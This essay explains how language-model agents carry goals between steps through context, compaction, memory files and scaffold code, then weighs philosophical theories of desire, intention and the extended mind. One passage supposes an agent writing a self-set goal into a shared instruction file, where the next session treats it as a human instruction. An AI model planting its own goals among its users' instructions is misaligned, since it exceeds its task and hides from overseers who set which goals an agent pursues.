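# Where a language-model agent's goals are held: memory files, to-do lists and reflection loops

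## What carries a goal from one step of an agent to the next?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and repair software, are examples. These agents write plans, to-do lists, and files of facts and intentions for their own later use. Some of this text states goals, and an agent may act on a goal long after writing it down. What holds the goal in the meantime is an open question. It might be the language model, the software around it, or the two together. On one view, the notes are part of the agent's mind, as a diary might be for a person with a failing memory. On another, nothing holds the goal between steps, and the model works it out again from the text each time.

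Which view is right depends in part on how the agent is built. The *model* is the trained neural network. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while the agent runs. The *scaffold*, which engineers often call a harness, is the ordinary software around the model. It builds the model's input, runs the commands in the model's output and stores files. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, but does not specify which part has the goals.

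### One turn of the loop

The smallest scaffold among the eleven is mini-SWE-agent, a research baseline of about 100 lines of Python. It keeps a list of messages. At the start it puts two on the list: a system prompt (standing instructions about the agent's role and tools) and a user message with the task. From then on it repeats one cycle:

1. The scaffold checks the limits on cost and steps, then sends the model every message on the list.
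2. The model outputs text that includes a command, and the scaffold adds this output to the list.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the list.

The cycle ends when an exit message appears or the run reaches a limit. Larger scaffolds offer dozens of tools, and the model selects one by outputting a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names the tool and its inputs. Nine of the eleven systems are still built around this cycle.

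All the text that the model receives when it produces an output is its *context*. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, write the context at step *t* and the output that follows from it as

$$h_t = (I, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

where *I* is the system prompt and the task, each *a* is an output of the model, each *o* is what came back from the tools, and π with the subscript θ is the model with its weights. The new output is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the weights and on *h*. Earlier steps can affect it only by way of the text in *h*.

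Suppose someone starts an agent with a shell and a folder of records about a small town, but gives it no task. At the first step, the model outputs a command that writes the line "catalogue the town's old street names" to the file notes.txt, and the scaffold runs it. The line is now both on the disk and in the list of messages, which contains the command. At the second step, the scaffold sends the model this list, and the model outputs a command to search the folder for old maps. The file played no part in this, since the model's input would have been identical if someone had deleted notes.txt between the two steps.

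### What outlasts a call

Language models are stateless, meaning that they keep no information from one call to the next (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, 2023). Therefore, only the weights, the text of the context, cached internal states, files, or the scaffold's code and settings can link one step of an agent to the next.

The model's weights are the same at every step. They may well explain why this model, left idle with a folder of town records, produced a plan about street names and not about drains, but they cannot carry a record of that plan, because nothing that happens during the run changes them. The context carries that record for as long as the scaffold keeps sending it. A file of notes can carry it much longer, but has no effect on the model's output until something copies its text into the context. Scaffold code determines which text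 reaches the model, because it contains the template for the system prompt, the rule for when to shorten the history and the names of the files to load at the start.

As a model processes text, it computes intermediate values for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Model providers often cache these values so that a later call with the same opening can skip the work. Scaffold developers design their prompts to take advantage of this. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, keeps the opening of its prompts exactly the same from turn to turn. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that compress this cache, leaving the sequence of tokens unchanged, from methods that rewrite the text itself. If the provider drops the cache, the model can compute it again from the same text, but it is disputed whether the cache holds a goal in some sense that the text does not.

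Everything else is lost when the call ends, including every intermediate value outside the cache and every output that the random draw could have produced but didn't. Reasoning can be lost too. Many models write out their "thinking" before they answer, and Google's Gemini CLI leaves it out of the history it saves. If the thinking at the first step compared street names with parish boundaries and settled on street names, the second step in such a scaffold would start from the choice without the comparison.

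Sumers and colleagues arrange these pieces into a framework, CoALA, that borrows from older symbolic programs such as Soar. A CoALA agent has a working memory, a data structure that persists across calls to the model and holds recent observations, intermediate results and the agent's active goals. For each call, the scaffold builds the model's input from part of working memory, then parses the output back into working memory. The agent also has three long-term memories: episodic (past experience), semantic (knowledge about the world and the agent itself) and procedural (how to act). Procedural memory is implicit in the model's weights and explicit in the agent's code. In each decision cycle, the agent proposes possible actions, may evaluate them, then selects and executes one, which may be a write to long-term memory.

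CoALA thus places active goals in a structure that persists across calls to the model. This is a choice of vocabulary carried over from Soar, whose working memory also contained goals, and is not evidence of where goals are held. CoALA's scheme also fits the street-names file only loosely, because none of its three long-term memories is specifically for goals. Semantic memory comes closest, if the agent's knowledge about itself includes what it intends to do.

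### Kinds of notes

A note is any text that an agent writes and may receive again later. The main kinds of notes differ in who writes them and in what returns them to the agent.

| Kind | Who writes it | When it comes back | Can the model decline to read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad | The model, while working | With the history at each call; if it is a file, when the model opens it | Only if it is a file |
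| To-do list | The model, often through a planning tool | With the history, or when the model opens the plan file | Only if it is a file that the scaffold does not load |
| Memory file | The user, the model or a background process | At the start of a session, or on a tool call | Only if it waits for a tool call |
| Reflection | The model, commenting on its own record | At the next turn or the next attempt | No, where the scaffold inserts it |
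| Compaction summary | A model, on the scaffold's instruction | At each call until the next compaction | No |

The last column depends on whether the model must take an action to read the stored text. A model can fail to open a file, but it always processes everything in its context, although its output may show no trace of what was there. When a scaffold loads a note automatically, the model does not have to decide whether to read it. Otherwise, the note is read only if the model looks for it.

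Some notes don't fit neatly into the table. In the plan mode of Mistral Vibe, the French company Mistral's coding agent, the plan is a file, the only one the model may write to, and a review step comes before the work. Reflection is the most loosely used of the five terms. Sumers and colleagues describe Reflexion, a method in which the model comments on a failed attempt and the scaffold adds the comment ("there is no dishwasher in kitchen", for instance) to the context of later attempts. Barbaste and colleagues also use the word for Aider, an older coding agent whose scaffold sends errors from automatic code checks and tests back to the model, up to three times by default. The checking software, rather than the model, writes this feedback.

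### Compaction

The list of messages grows with every turn, but a model can accept only a limited amount of text at once. Its accuracy also tends to fall as the input gets longer, well before it reaches that limit. Most production scaffolds respond with *compaction*, which replaces a long context with a summary so that the agent can continue. Compaction is routine. Chen and colleagues cite advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work, and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks.

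The procedure in Jiang and colleagues is typical. When the context reaches a set length, the scaffold adds a fixed instruction to the end of it, and the model writes a handover note on progress, key observations and possible next steps. The scaffold then builds a new context

$$\tilde{h}_t = (I, m_t, a_{t-k}, o_{t-k}, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

in which *m* is the summary. The system prompt and the task stay word for word, and so do the last *k* exchanges (in their experiments *k* was 1). Everything between them goes. At the next compaction the model summarises a context that already includes the first summary, so an early event may reach a late step as a summary of a summary.

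Suppose the street-names agent runs for sixty steps and then compacts its history. The goal sentence entered the history at step 1 and is in neither the system prompt nor the latest exchanges, so what the model receives of it at step 61 depends on the summary. The summary might contain the exact words, a paraphrase such as "documenting local place names", a pointer to notes.txt, or nothing about the goal. It can also change the goal outright. The file is still on the disk in all these cases, but the model would have to open it.

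Scaffolds treat such a sentence differently. Mistral Vibe restores the user's earlier messages alongside the summary. This preserves the original task but doesn't help preserve the street-names sentence, which was never a user message. The open-source agent OpenCode makes a separate model call, without tools, to write the summary under fixed headings, starting with "Objective". The call includes the previous summary and an instruction to keep what is still true and remove what is stale. In the March 2026 source snapshot that Barbaste and colleagues read, Claude Code restores up to five files after compacting, so the exact sentence returns if notes.txt is one of them. Hermes protects the first three messages and a recent stretch, so a goal from the agent's first output could survive. A goal from its twentieth output would have to survive in the summary once it was no longer recent enough to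 be protected.

Not every scaffold summarises. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the code of thirteen open-source coding agents and found seven strategies for handling a context that grows too long. SWE-agent keeps the first and latest tool results and cuts the ones in between. Prometheus keeps a separate list of messages for each stage of its work and clears some of the lists before a retry, so a sentence from one stage may never reach another. Cline lets the model trigger compaction. Gemini CLI writes a summary, then has the model check it for lost information in an extra call. mini-SWE-agent does nothing to shorten the context and crashes when it overflows.

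The timing of the summary also varies. Usually the agent stops while a model writes the summary, then resumes from it. Chen and colleagues instead let the agent continue from the full context while a second process writes the summary. Another model then compares the summary with the steps the agent has taken in the meantime, which averaged about two in their web-search tests and nearly four in their coding tests. If the summary has left out something those steps relied on, the system corrects it.

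Compaction can remove text from the context without removing it from storage. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, treats compaction as part of controlling the boundary between the active context and durable records of the task. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compares five coding scaffolds and reports that all five compact, but that they store their sessions in different forms, from plain append-only text files to a database. OpenHands, another open-source agent, never deletes an event from its log; compaction only changes the view of the log that the model receives. The street-names sentence would therefore remain in the log in full, but it would not influence the next output unless something fetched it.

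### A new session

Suppose the user closes the program and starts it again the next day. The new list of messages contains the system prompt and whatever the user types. The sentence about street names is in a file on the disk. It can get back into the context if the scaffold loads the file, the model opens it, or some other process has copied the sentence to a place the scaffold does load text from.

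Most of the interactive scaffolds load certain files by name. Codex looks for AGENTS.md, Claude Code for CLAUDE.md, and Gemini CLI for GEMINI.md. None of them looks for notes.txt, so in the example the model, again without a task, sees that file's contents only if it happens to look through the folder. If the agent had written the same words in AGENTS.md, Codex would have loaded them into the model's context before the model produced anything.

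Real designs for *memory files*, notes that outlast the session in which the agent wrote them, spread out widely from here. Rombaut found that five of his thirteen agents kept nothing between sessions, most of them systems built to run on benchmarks, where each task is meant to be independent. Barbaste and colleagues sort the rest of the field by who writes the memory and who reviews it:

- In Codex, a background process extracts memories from the records of recent sessions, and a separate internal agent merges them into files. In the version that Rombaut read, one model did the extracting and another the merging, so the model that later reads a memory need not be the one that wrote it.
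- Gemini CLI has a background agent that goes through finished sessions and leaves proposed changes in an inbox, which the user accepts or rejects. Its main model can also edit memory files directly.
- Hermes gives the model two small files, of 2,200 and 1,375 characters, and loads a frozen copy of them. A line that the model adds in the middle of a session goes to the disk at once, but the loaded copy does not change during that session.
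- OpenClaw, a personal assistant that works through messaging services, runs a separate memory agent just before each reply.

These descriptions go out of date quickly. Rombaut recorded that Gemini CLI's model had a dedicated tool for saving memories, but by July 2026 Google had removed it, and the system prompt stated that no such tool existed. He also listed OpenHands among the agents without persistent memory, but the July version has a prompt section that instructs the model to save lasting facts in AGENTS.md. Both studies describe code, and neither measured how often a model reads an old note and acts on it.

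The distinction between a compaction and a new session depends on the scaffold. When Hermes compacts, it closes the session and opens a child session linked to its parent. In Pi, a deliberately minimal agent, the user can move back to an earlier point in the conversation, but this doesn't change the files. If the user moved back to before step 1, the street-names sentence would no longer be in the agent's context but would still be on disk. OpenCode takes snapshots of the files as it works, so it can undo the conversation and the file changes together.

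### Three authors of a written goal

The sentence in notes.txt is unusual because the agent wrote it unprompted. Other people write most of the goals in an agent's context. The user, or the operator who deploys the agent for others, writes the task and often a file of project instructions. The scaffold's developer writes the system prompt, which is full of aims and prohibitions. The prompts in six of the eleven scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues read include nearly identical instructions not to do more than the user asked. Developers also revise these goals without consulting anyone who uses the agent. Between April and July 2026, Mistral replaced a rule against committing code (recording changes in the project's history) with instructions for how to do it. OpenAI delivers Codex's standing instructions from its own servers and can change them without releasing a new version of the program.

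An agent's loop carries goals forward in different ways depending on who set them. Scaffold code puts the developer's goals into every call. The user's task keeps its exact wording through compaction in the design that Jiang and colleagues describe, and in Mistral Vibe. A *self-set goal*, one that the agent wrote down without being told to pursue it, has no comparable protection in most of these designs. It lasts only as long as summaries include it or the file that records it is loaded again. This difference reflects engineering priorities, since people build coding agents to finish what users ask for. It does not show that self-set goals are any less real while they last.

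The record of who wrote a goal can also be lost between steps. Mistral Vibe's prompt ranks sources of instruction in seven levels, with critical rules at the top, the user next, project files below that, and text from outside sources at the bottom, which the model is to treat as data. None of the levels is for the agent's own notes. A note that the agent saves in AGENTS.md would take the rank of a project file, and OpenHands directs its model to save lasting facts in that file. The old memory tool in Gemini CLI put its entries under the heading "Gemini Added Memories", but an ordinary edit adds no such heading. If the agent had written "catalogue the town's old street names" into a shared instruction file, the next day's session would have opened with that line among other instructions, and nothing in the model's context would have shown that no person had asked for it.

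## When does a sentence in a file count as a goal?

Writing "learn Portuguese" on a wall calendar does not make the calendar want to learn Portuguese. Likewise, the line "catalogue the town's old street names" in an agent's notes.txt may not mean that the agent wants the catalogue. Or, for an agent, wanting the catalogue may simply consist of having that line in its files.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a version of the second view in *AI Wellbeing*. They ask whether an AI system can be better or worse off. On all the major theories of wellbeing, the answer depends partly on the system's mental life. They compare the model to a cerebral cortex because it does most of the processing. The agent's files record its beliefs, desires and plans in English, and the program around the model gives these sentences those roles by determining how the model processes them. The philosophers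 find it unclear whether a model without such a program has desires stable enough to make it an agent.

### The Smallville agents

Their main example is Smallville, an early system introduced in *Generative Agents* (2023). It was a simulated town whose characters each ran on calls to a language model, gpt-3.5-turbo. Every character started with a short English biography that covered its occupation, relationships and goals. Sorbonne Université's course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe the loop. At each time step, the program collected the biography, current goals, recent observations and relevant memories of each of the 25 characters into a prompt. It asked the model what the character should do next, carried out the answer in the town, and recorded what the character then observed.

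These records went into a "memory stream", a growing list of English sentences. The stream was too long to send whole, so the program selected memories for each prompt, partly by how important the model had rated them on a scale from 1 to 10. The coding agents described above instead resend their history until they have to shorten it. In reflection, the model drew general conclusions from a character's memories, for example about the character's values and relationships. In planning, it wrote a detailed plan for the character's day, which it could revise as events occurred. Reflections and plans went into the stream alongside the observations, so the program could include an old plan in a later prompt as a memory.

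The researchers gave one character, Isabella Rodriguez, an initial intent to hold a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. She asked another character, Maria, to help decorate, and Maria agreed. That night Maria invited Klaus. Five characters came to the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that Isabella met every resident of the town, asked each what activities they would like, and used the answers in her planning. *Generative Agents* notes that the characters could instead have ignored the intent, forgotten to pass on the invitation or forgotten to come.

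### Four theories of desire

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the leading theories of what beliefs and desires are and ask what each implies about an agent like Isabella, without choosing among them.

Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus defended *dispositionalism*. On Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Each definition uses the other, so an observer has to attribute beliefs and desires together to fit the agent's behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a Smallville agent's belief that *P* is the state of having a sentence with that content in its memory stream, and the best candidate for a desire is the state of having a sentence there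 of the form "You desire that *P*". Isabella's description contained the party goal, and her invitations and questions were what one would expect from someone disposed to make a party happen. Some philosophers also require a desire to direct the agent's attention, which the Smallville agents' goals do, because the agents consider them when deciding whether to attend to something new.

These dispositions belong to the whole running program. Removing the code that copied Isabella's biography into her prompts would have ended the disposition, even though the sentence about the party would still have been on the disk. On this theory, the sentence can be at most the basis of a desire, and only while the rest of the system keeps using it.

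According to *interpretationism*, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that an observer can make sense of as rational given those beliefs and desires. This definition might seem to give desires to thermometers, so Dennett counts an attribution only where it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think Isabella meets this condition, because without the goal of a party there is little to connect her many conversations. An interpreter who watched the street-names agent search for old maps would attribute the same goal to it whether or not notes.txt still existed. Interpretationism therefore supports the claim that an agent has a goal, but it doesn't help much with where the goal is.

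*Representationalism* says more about location. It holds that to desire something is to have an internal representation of it with the right causal powers. According to Jerry Fodor, a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if the states it describes meet three conditions:

1. They have meanings that the world can match or fail to match, as a belief can be true and a desire satisfied.
2. They have causal powers.
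3. The generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. One such generalisation is that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to deny that the Smallville agents meet all three conditions. The agents' memories are meaningful English sentences. Whether a sentence is in memory directly affects what the agent does, and people can predict the agent's behaviour from what the sentences mean. Fodor also argued that people think in a "language of thought", an internal language with its own grammar. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that Smallville agents have one too, and that it is English.

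Fodor's second condition matters for the street-names agent because only one of its two copies of the goal, the one in the context, affects the second step. If the desire is a sentence with causal powers, that copy is a better candidate at that moment than the one on the disk.

The last theory is David Lewis's *functionalism*. It starts by collecting the platitudes of everyday psychology, replaces the words "belief" and "desire" in them with variables, and claims that something plays the roles that remain. With a single platitude, the result would be

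$$\exists B\,\exists D:\ \text{if } D(p) \text{ and } B(a \text{ would bring about } p), \text{ then the agent tends to do } a$$

where *p* is an outcome and *a* an action. Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence. The real one would join a great many platitudes, because all sorts of states could satisfy one alone. Whatever states in the agent satisfy the whole set are its beliefs and desires. In Smallville, *D* might be the state of having "You desire that *p*" in memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that Lewis's theory gives language agents beliefs and desires almost directly, since developers design the stored text to work as everyday psychology describes.

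Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that on some theories, language agents might not have beliefs or desires. Psychofunctionalism defines the roles of belief and desire by what science discovers about human cognition, and a language agent's internal workings may be too unlike a person's to fill them. Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to conscious experience in what makes a belief, so an agent without experiences would be at best a borderline believer. Smithies argues in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when imagining it. If an agent feels nothing, no sentence in its files can be a desire in this sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could act from duty without any pleasure, and that most theories do not tie desire to consciousness.

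### A queue that stores the opposite

The case from Fodor and Lewis depends on the stored sentences working as their words suggest, which they may not do. A critic of the two philosophers made this point in an online discussion, using BabyAGI, an early open-source agent that kept its tasks in a queue. Suppose someone adds a function that reverses the meaning of each task as it enters the queue and reverses it again as it leaves. If the agent receives the task of cataloguing street names, the queue stores "Do not catalogue street names", and the function restores the original wording before the agent starts work. Anyone who read the queue as plain English would get the agent's goals backwards. The critic accepted that such text usually means what it appears to mean, and objected only to the claim that an agent's architecture guarantees this.

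The philosophers replied that they had meant no such guarantee, only that someone who knows any particular agent's architecture can translate its stored text into what the text does in the system. In the altered BabyAGI, "do not" in the queue translates to "do", so an informed reader can tell that the agent plans to catalogue street names.

The reply deals with the example, but it means that one can't find out what an agent wants just by opening its files. The language of thought in the altered BabyAGI is English plus a rule for reading it. This rule is easy to find in the scaffold's code. But the model also affects what a stored sentence does, and nobody can read its weights in the same way. One model might output steps towards a catalogue when the street-names line appears in its context. Another might treat the line as a record of finished work, or as text that someone else left in the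 folder. Inspecting the scaffold would not reveal the difference, so part of the translation has to come from testing how the model responds.

### Bradley's doubts about behaviour and architecture

Even a correct translation into beliefs and desires assumes that the agent has them. Bradley (2025) questions this assumption in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*. He argues that a careful look at how language agents behave and are built raises doubts about whether they have the kind of mental states that matter for wellbeing. He also thinks that work on AI wellbeing needs to engage more deeply with research on belief and desire in philosophy and cognitive science.

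The doubt about behaviour matters because all four theories require more than one success. Dispositions cover many possible circumstances, and Fodor's third condition and Lewis's platitudes are general claims about what an agent tends to do. A party with five guests is encouraging, but it doesn't show what Isabella would have done if the café had closed or if a better offer had come up for the same evening. The program also repeatedly put her goals into her prompts, so the party is little evidence of whether she would have kept the goal without the reminders.

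Ned Block imagined a machine that later philosophers nicknamed "Blockhead". It holds a vast table with a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation, and it answers by looking up the reply. From outside it might be indistinguishable from a thoughtful person, yet few people would credit it with thoughts. If that judgement is right, correct behaviour is not enough for thought, and the architecture that produces the behaviour also matters. In Smallville the surrounding program was simple, and the model itself turned "plan a party" into an invitation to Maria.

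*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that language models have robust internal representations, but leaves open whether they have robust dispositions to act. The representations are evidence against treating a model as a lookup table. The uncertainty about dispositions puts desire in more doubt than belief, because on most of these theories desire depends on what a system is disposed to do. A scaffold might provide some of the missing stability by presenting the same goal at every step. The disposition would then belong to the agent, even if the model alone lacked it.

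### Butlin: a represented goal is not yet a desire

The philosopher Patrick Butlin accepts that Smallville agents are agents with goals, but denies that these goals are desires. His paper *The Agency in Language Agents* responds to an early manuscript of *AI Wellbeing*. According to Butlin's abstract on PhilPeople, it is not obvious that language agents are agents at all, since they select their outputs by querying language models.

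Butlin's test for agency concerns instrumental value, the usefulness of an output for reaching a goal. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argued that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to rewards, is sensitive to this value, while supervised learning, which trains a system on examples of correct outputs, is not. Under the criterion he applies to language agents, given in the slides from Sorbonne Université, an agent is something whose outputs this sensitivity can explain. It must be able to change itself in response to information about goals, so that over several steps it becomes more likely to promote them. This excludes image classifiers, systems that behave usefully only because their designers knew what would work, and lucky changes that reflect no general capacity to learn.

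By this test, a plain language model used as a chatbot is a borderline case. A chatbot whose developers have trained it further on human ratings passes, though the sensitivity operates on single tokens. Smallville agents pass because memory, reflection and explicit goals let them learn to select useful actions. Reflexion, a method that carries comments on a failed attempt into later attempts, passes most clearly. By contrast, *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) argues that the best models of the time were not yet agents, although the Smallville architecture combined with other modules might make one.

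During a run of Smallville, the text in the memory stream changed, but the model's weights did not. If Butlin is right that the Smallville agents count as agents because they change themselves in response to information about their goals, then what changes must include that text.

Butlin's argument about desire starts from an example by Warren Quinn, who imagined being in an odd state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off. He sees no value or advantage in turning radios on, and the state has no connection with anything else he cares about. But it combines with his beliefs to produce action, much as a desire would. If a radio is on a high shelf, he might look for a ladder. Intuitively, though, he has no reason to turn on radios. Butlin concludes that a state which merely combines with beliefs to produce goal-directed action may not be a desire.

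He therefore adds two conditions, which the slides from Sorbonne Université set out. The first is use in practical reasoning. The process that selects actions must be subject to a standard of success, under which selecting an action that does not promote the goal is a failure. The second concerns how desires arise and change. In people, several processes tend to make desires cohere. Desires share underlying reward signals, frustration prompts people to revise desires that conflict, activities strengthen some desires and let others fade, and people endorse or repress desires on reflection. Smallville goals fail this condition because designers fixed them, and reflection operated on the characters' memories, not their goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account of reflection differs slightly in including generalisations about a character's values, but generalising about values is still some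 way from a process that changes them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss Quinn's example, along with one from Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined someone being offered a harmless but addictive drug, which they would crave and receive every morning, with no pleasure or pain. Accepting would add to the person's satisfied desires without improving their life. To handle such cases, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini borrow Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to seek something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that a language agent is genuinely attracted to an action when the disposition comes from reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals, and not from habit or interference.

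This test works for derived aims, such as Isabella's wish to talk to Maria about decorations, but not for the basic goal behind them. Quinn's man can reason well about ladders, so by this test he would be genuinely attracted to fetching one, even though his strange disposition is what leads him to fetch it. Isabella's basic goal was a sentence that researchers typed, and her reasoning about how to bring about the party cannot show that the party itself attracts her. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* finds that several existing accounts of genuine desire do badly on a range of cases, and proposes two others as better. On both, AI systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all. That would remove one special obstacle for machines, but Butlin's doubt about whether the stored goals are desires at all would remain.

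The definition of "goal" can be too strict here. Quinn's man has a goal in the ordinary sense that it explains why he is looking for a ladder, and both sides agree that language agents represent goals in this sense. Butlin's extra conditions matter most for judging whether satisfying a goal is good for the agent, and less for predicting what it will do next.

### A goal that no designer wrote

Butlin's complaint about Smallville depends partly on where the goals came from. The street-names agent is different, because its goal was self-set.

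Self-set goals have no obvious advantage in practical reasoning. Once the sentence is in the context, the model processes it by the same means as a sentence from a user. In both cases, the question is what training has taught the model to do with text that specifies a goal. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI (2026)* contrasts such systems with brains, which are fundamentally optimised to control behaviour and predict only as a by-product. Developers first optimise language models to predict text, then adapt them for control through tools and surrounding software. But later training can give a system a new function. Since Smallville, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models on whole tasks with tools, rewarding them for completing what the prompt specifies. Success and failure are more clearly part of this training than of text prediction, and this makes Butlin's first condition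 easier to meet than it was in 2023. The training still uses other people's goals. Whether it carries over to a goal that the model wrote itself needs testing, for example by removing the maps from the folder and seeing whether the agent turns to parish registers.

Butlin's second condition is harder to meet. No designer fixed the street-names goal, but the condition also requires a process that tends to make the agent's goals fit together. A random draw on another run might have produced "count the storm drains", and nothing in the loop would have checked either goal against the others in the file.

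Some of the human processes have partial counterparts in an agent. The model receives no reward during the run, but reward has shaped the weights that produce all its goals, so the goals may have something in common. If the search for maps fails, the model may output a revised goal, as a frustrated person might. Compaction can remove some stale material if the scaffold has the model drop it from the summary, as OpenCode does. A model that can edit its memory files can also reread the street-names line and delete it. Activity has the weakest counterpart. A hundred sessions of work on street names would leave the sentence unchanged, although the notes around it might grow and make the work easier to continue.

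How much this counts against the agent depends on whether coherence is necessary for desire or only typical of human desire, a question that Sorbonne Université lists as open. Shea gives Butlin's emphasis on coherence some independent support, arguing in *Representation and Agency* that agents characteristically have various mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent. But people keep incompatible desires for years, and nobody concludes that they have no desires. A self-set goal would come closer to meeting the coherence condition than Isabella's party did if the scaffold included regular review, but hardly any closer if the agent wrote the goal once and never revisited it.

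A stricter standard would exclude both. *Transforming Agency (2024)* holds that a language model does not generate its own norms or goals. The street-names line is not a decisive counterexample, because the training text contains many human projects, and a model can write a plausible one even if its success makes no difference to the model.

A line in a notes file may be closer to an intention than to a desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers of action now think that intentions are a separate kind of state, with their own role in long-term planning and in guiding action, and that no combination of desires and beliefs can replace them. A person can intend to take the left-hand path without being drawn to it, simply because they had to take one path. "Catalogue the town's old street names" resembles such an intention because it settles what the agent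 will do next when it could have done many other things, without requiring attraction or a long history of fitting in with other wants. An intention does need to affect later steps, so here too the copy in the context is a better candidate than the one in notes.txt.

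## Are an agent's notes part of its mind?

The copy of the goal in notes.txt had no influence on the agent's second step, but people also have beliefs and intentions that are not influencing them at the moment. Someone who is asleep still believes that Lisbon is in Portugal and still intends to fly there in June. If a sleeping person's memory can hold an intention, a closed file might too.

Clark and Chalmers (1998) make the best-known argument for a view of this kind in *The Extended Mind*. They argue that things outside the head, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's mind. They were writing about people, long before language-model agents existed.

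### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 on the screen, including the time to select the button. Kirsh and Maglio, who made these estimates in 1994, found that players often turn a shape on the screen to see whether it will fit, as well as to position it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates the image as fast as the game does. Using the implant would seem to count as thinking about the shape. Pressing the button involves the same computation, and the only obvious difference is that the computation happens outside the skull.

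The *parity principle* generalises from this case: a part of the world is part of a cognitive process if it does something that people would readily call cognitive inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers's main example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as a memory guides Inga's. They also imagine a twin of Otto, physically identical inside the skin, who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin would walk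 to 51st Street, and the difference between their beliefs would lie in their notebooks.

It is easy to make two language-model agents that differ only in their notes. Both can run on the same weights with the same system prompt, while one agent's folder contains a line about street names and the other's contains "count the town's storm drains". If each scaffold loads its file, the agents will probably start different projects. The notes explain the difference, since the weights are identical, but that isn't enough to make them part of either agent's mind, because two different requests from a user would have the same effect.

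The philosopher Gertler separates two claims in the argument. The first is that processing outside the brain, such as a calculator's, can be part of a person's thinking. The second, which she finds more contentious, is that a particular belief can lie outside the brain. Counting a goal stored in a notes file as part of an agent's mind requires the second claim, because a closed file is not processing anything.

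Clark and Chalmers do not claim that people believe everything they have written down. They identify four features of Otto's case:

1. *Constancy*: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents would be relevant.
2. *Access*: he can get the information without difficulty.
3. *Endorsement*: he accepts the information automatically when he retrieves it.
4. *Past endorsement*: he consciously accepted it at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

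Clark and Chalmers consider constancy, access and automatic endorsement crucial. They call past endorsement an arguable criterion, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later reply to critics, lists only the first three criteria.

### When the entry is an intention

Otto's notebook contains the address, but his wish to see the exhibition is in his head. Clark and Chalmers mention desire only briefly. They imagine a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant who remembers which meals that person likes, and suggest this might count as extended desire.

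Suppose instead that the notebook contains "Go to the exhibition on Saturday", and that Otto has forgotten the plan. When he wants to go somewhere, he has a reason to open the notebook and look up the address. But the plan is useless unless he opens the notebook by Saturday, and he needs something else to prompt him to do that, such as an alarm or a habit of looking every morning.

Endorsing a plan also means treating the question of what to do as settled and acting accordingly, whereas endorsing an address means taking it as true, which Otto can find to be wrong by checking a street sign. If he reconsiders whether to go each time he reads the entry, the entry works more like a suggestion than an intention.

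People often keep their intentions outside their heads. In *Getting Things Done*, Heylighen and Vidal (2007) examine David Allen's productivity method of that name, which relies on written to-do lists. They review theories of situated, embodied and distributed cognition, which explain thinking partly by a person's body and surroundings, and conclude that the brain relies heavily on the environment as an external memory. Their account gives a to-do list a real part in how people plan and act. That may not make the list part of the mind, since people also rely heavily on spectacles and maps, which may only be tools.

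A written list can make a task easier without improving anyone's memory. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of the external supports engineers build for models, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) use Donald Norman's example of a shopping list, which changes the problem of recalling the items into the easier problem of recognising them. Similarly, a model with a memory store can retrieve past information instead of regenerating it from its weights. Zhou and colleagues take from Clark and Chalmers the lesson that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice that affects performance. They explicitly don't commit to the stronger claim about what a mind includes. Engineers may not need that claim, but it matters for whether the street-names agent still has its goal overnight, while the program is closed.

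### The four conditions and a notes file

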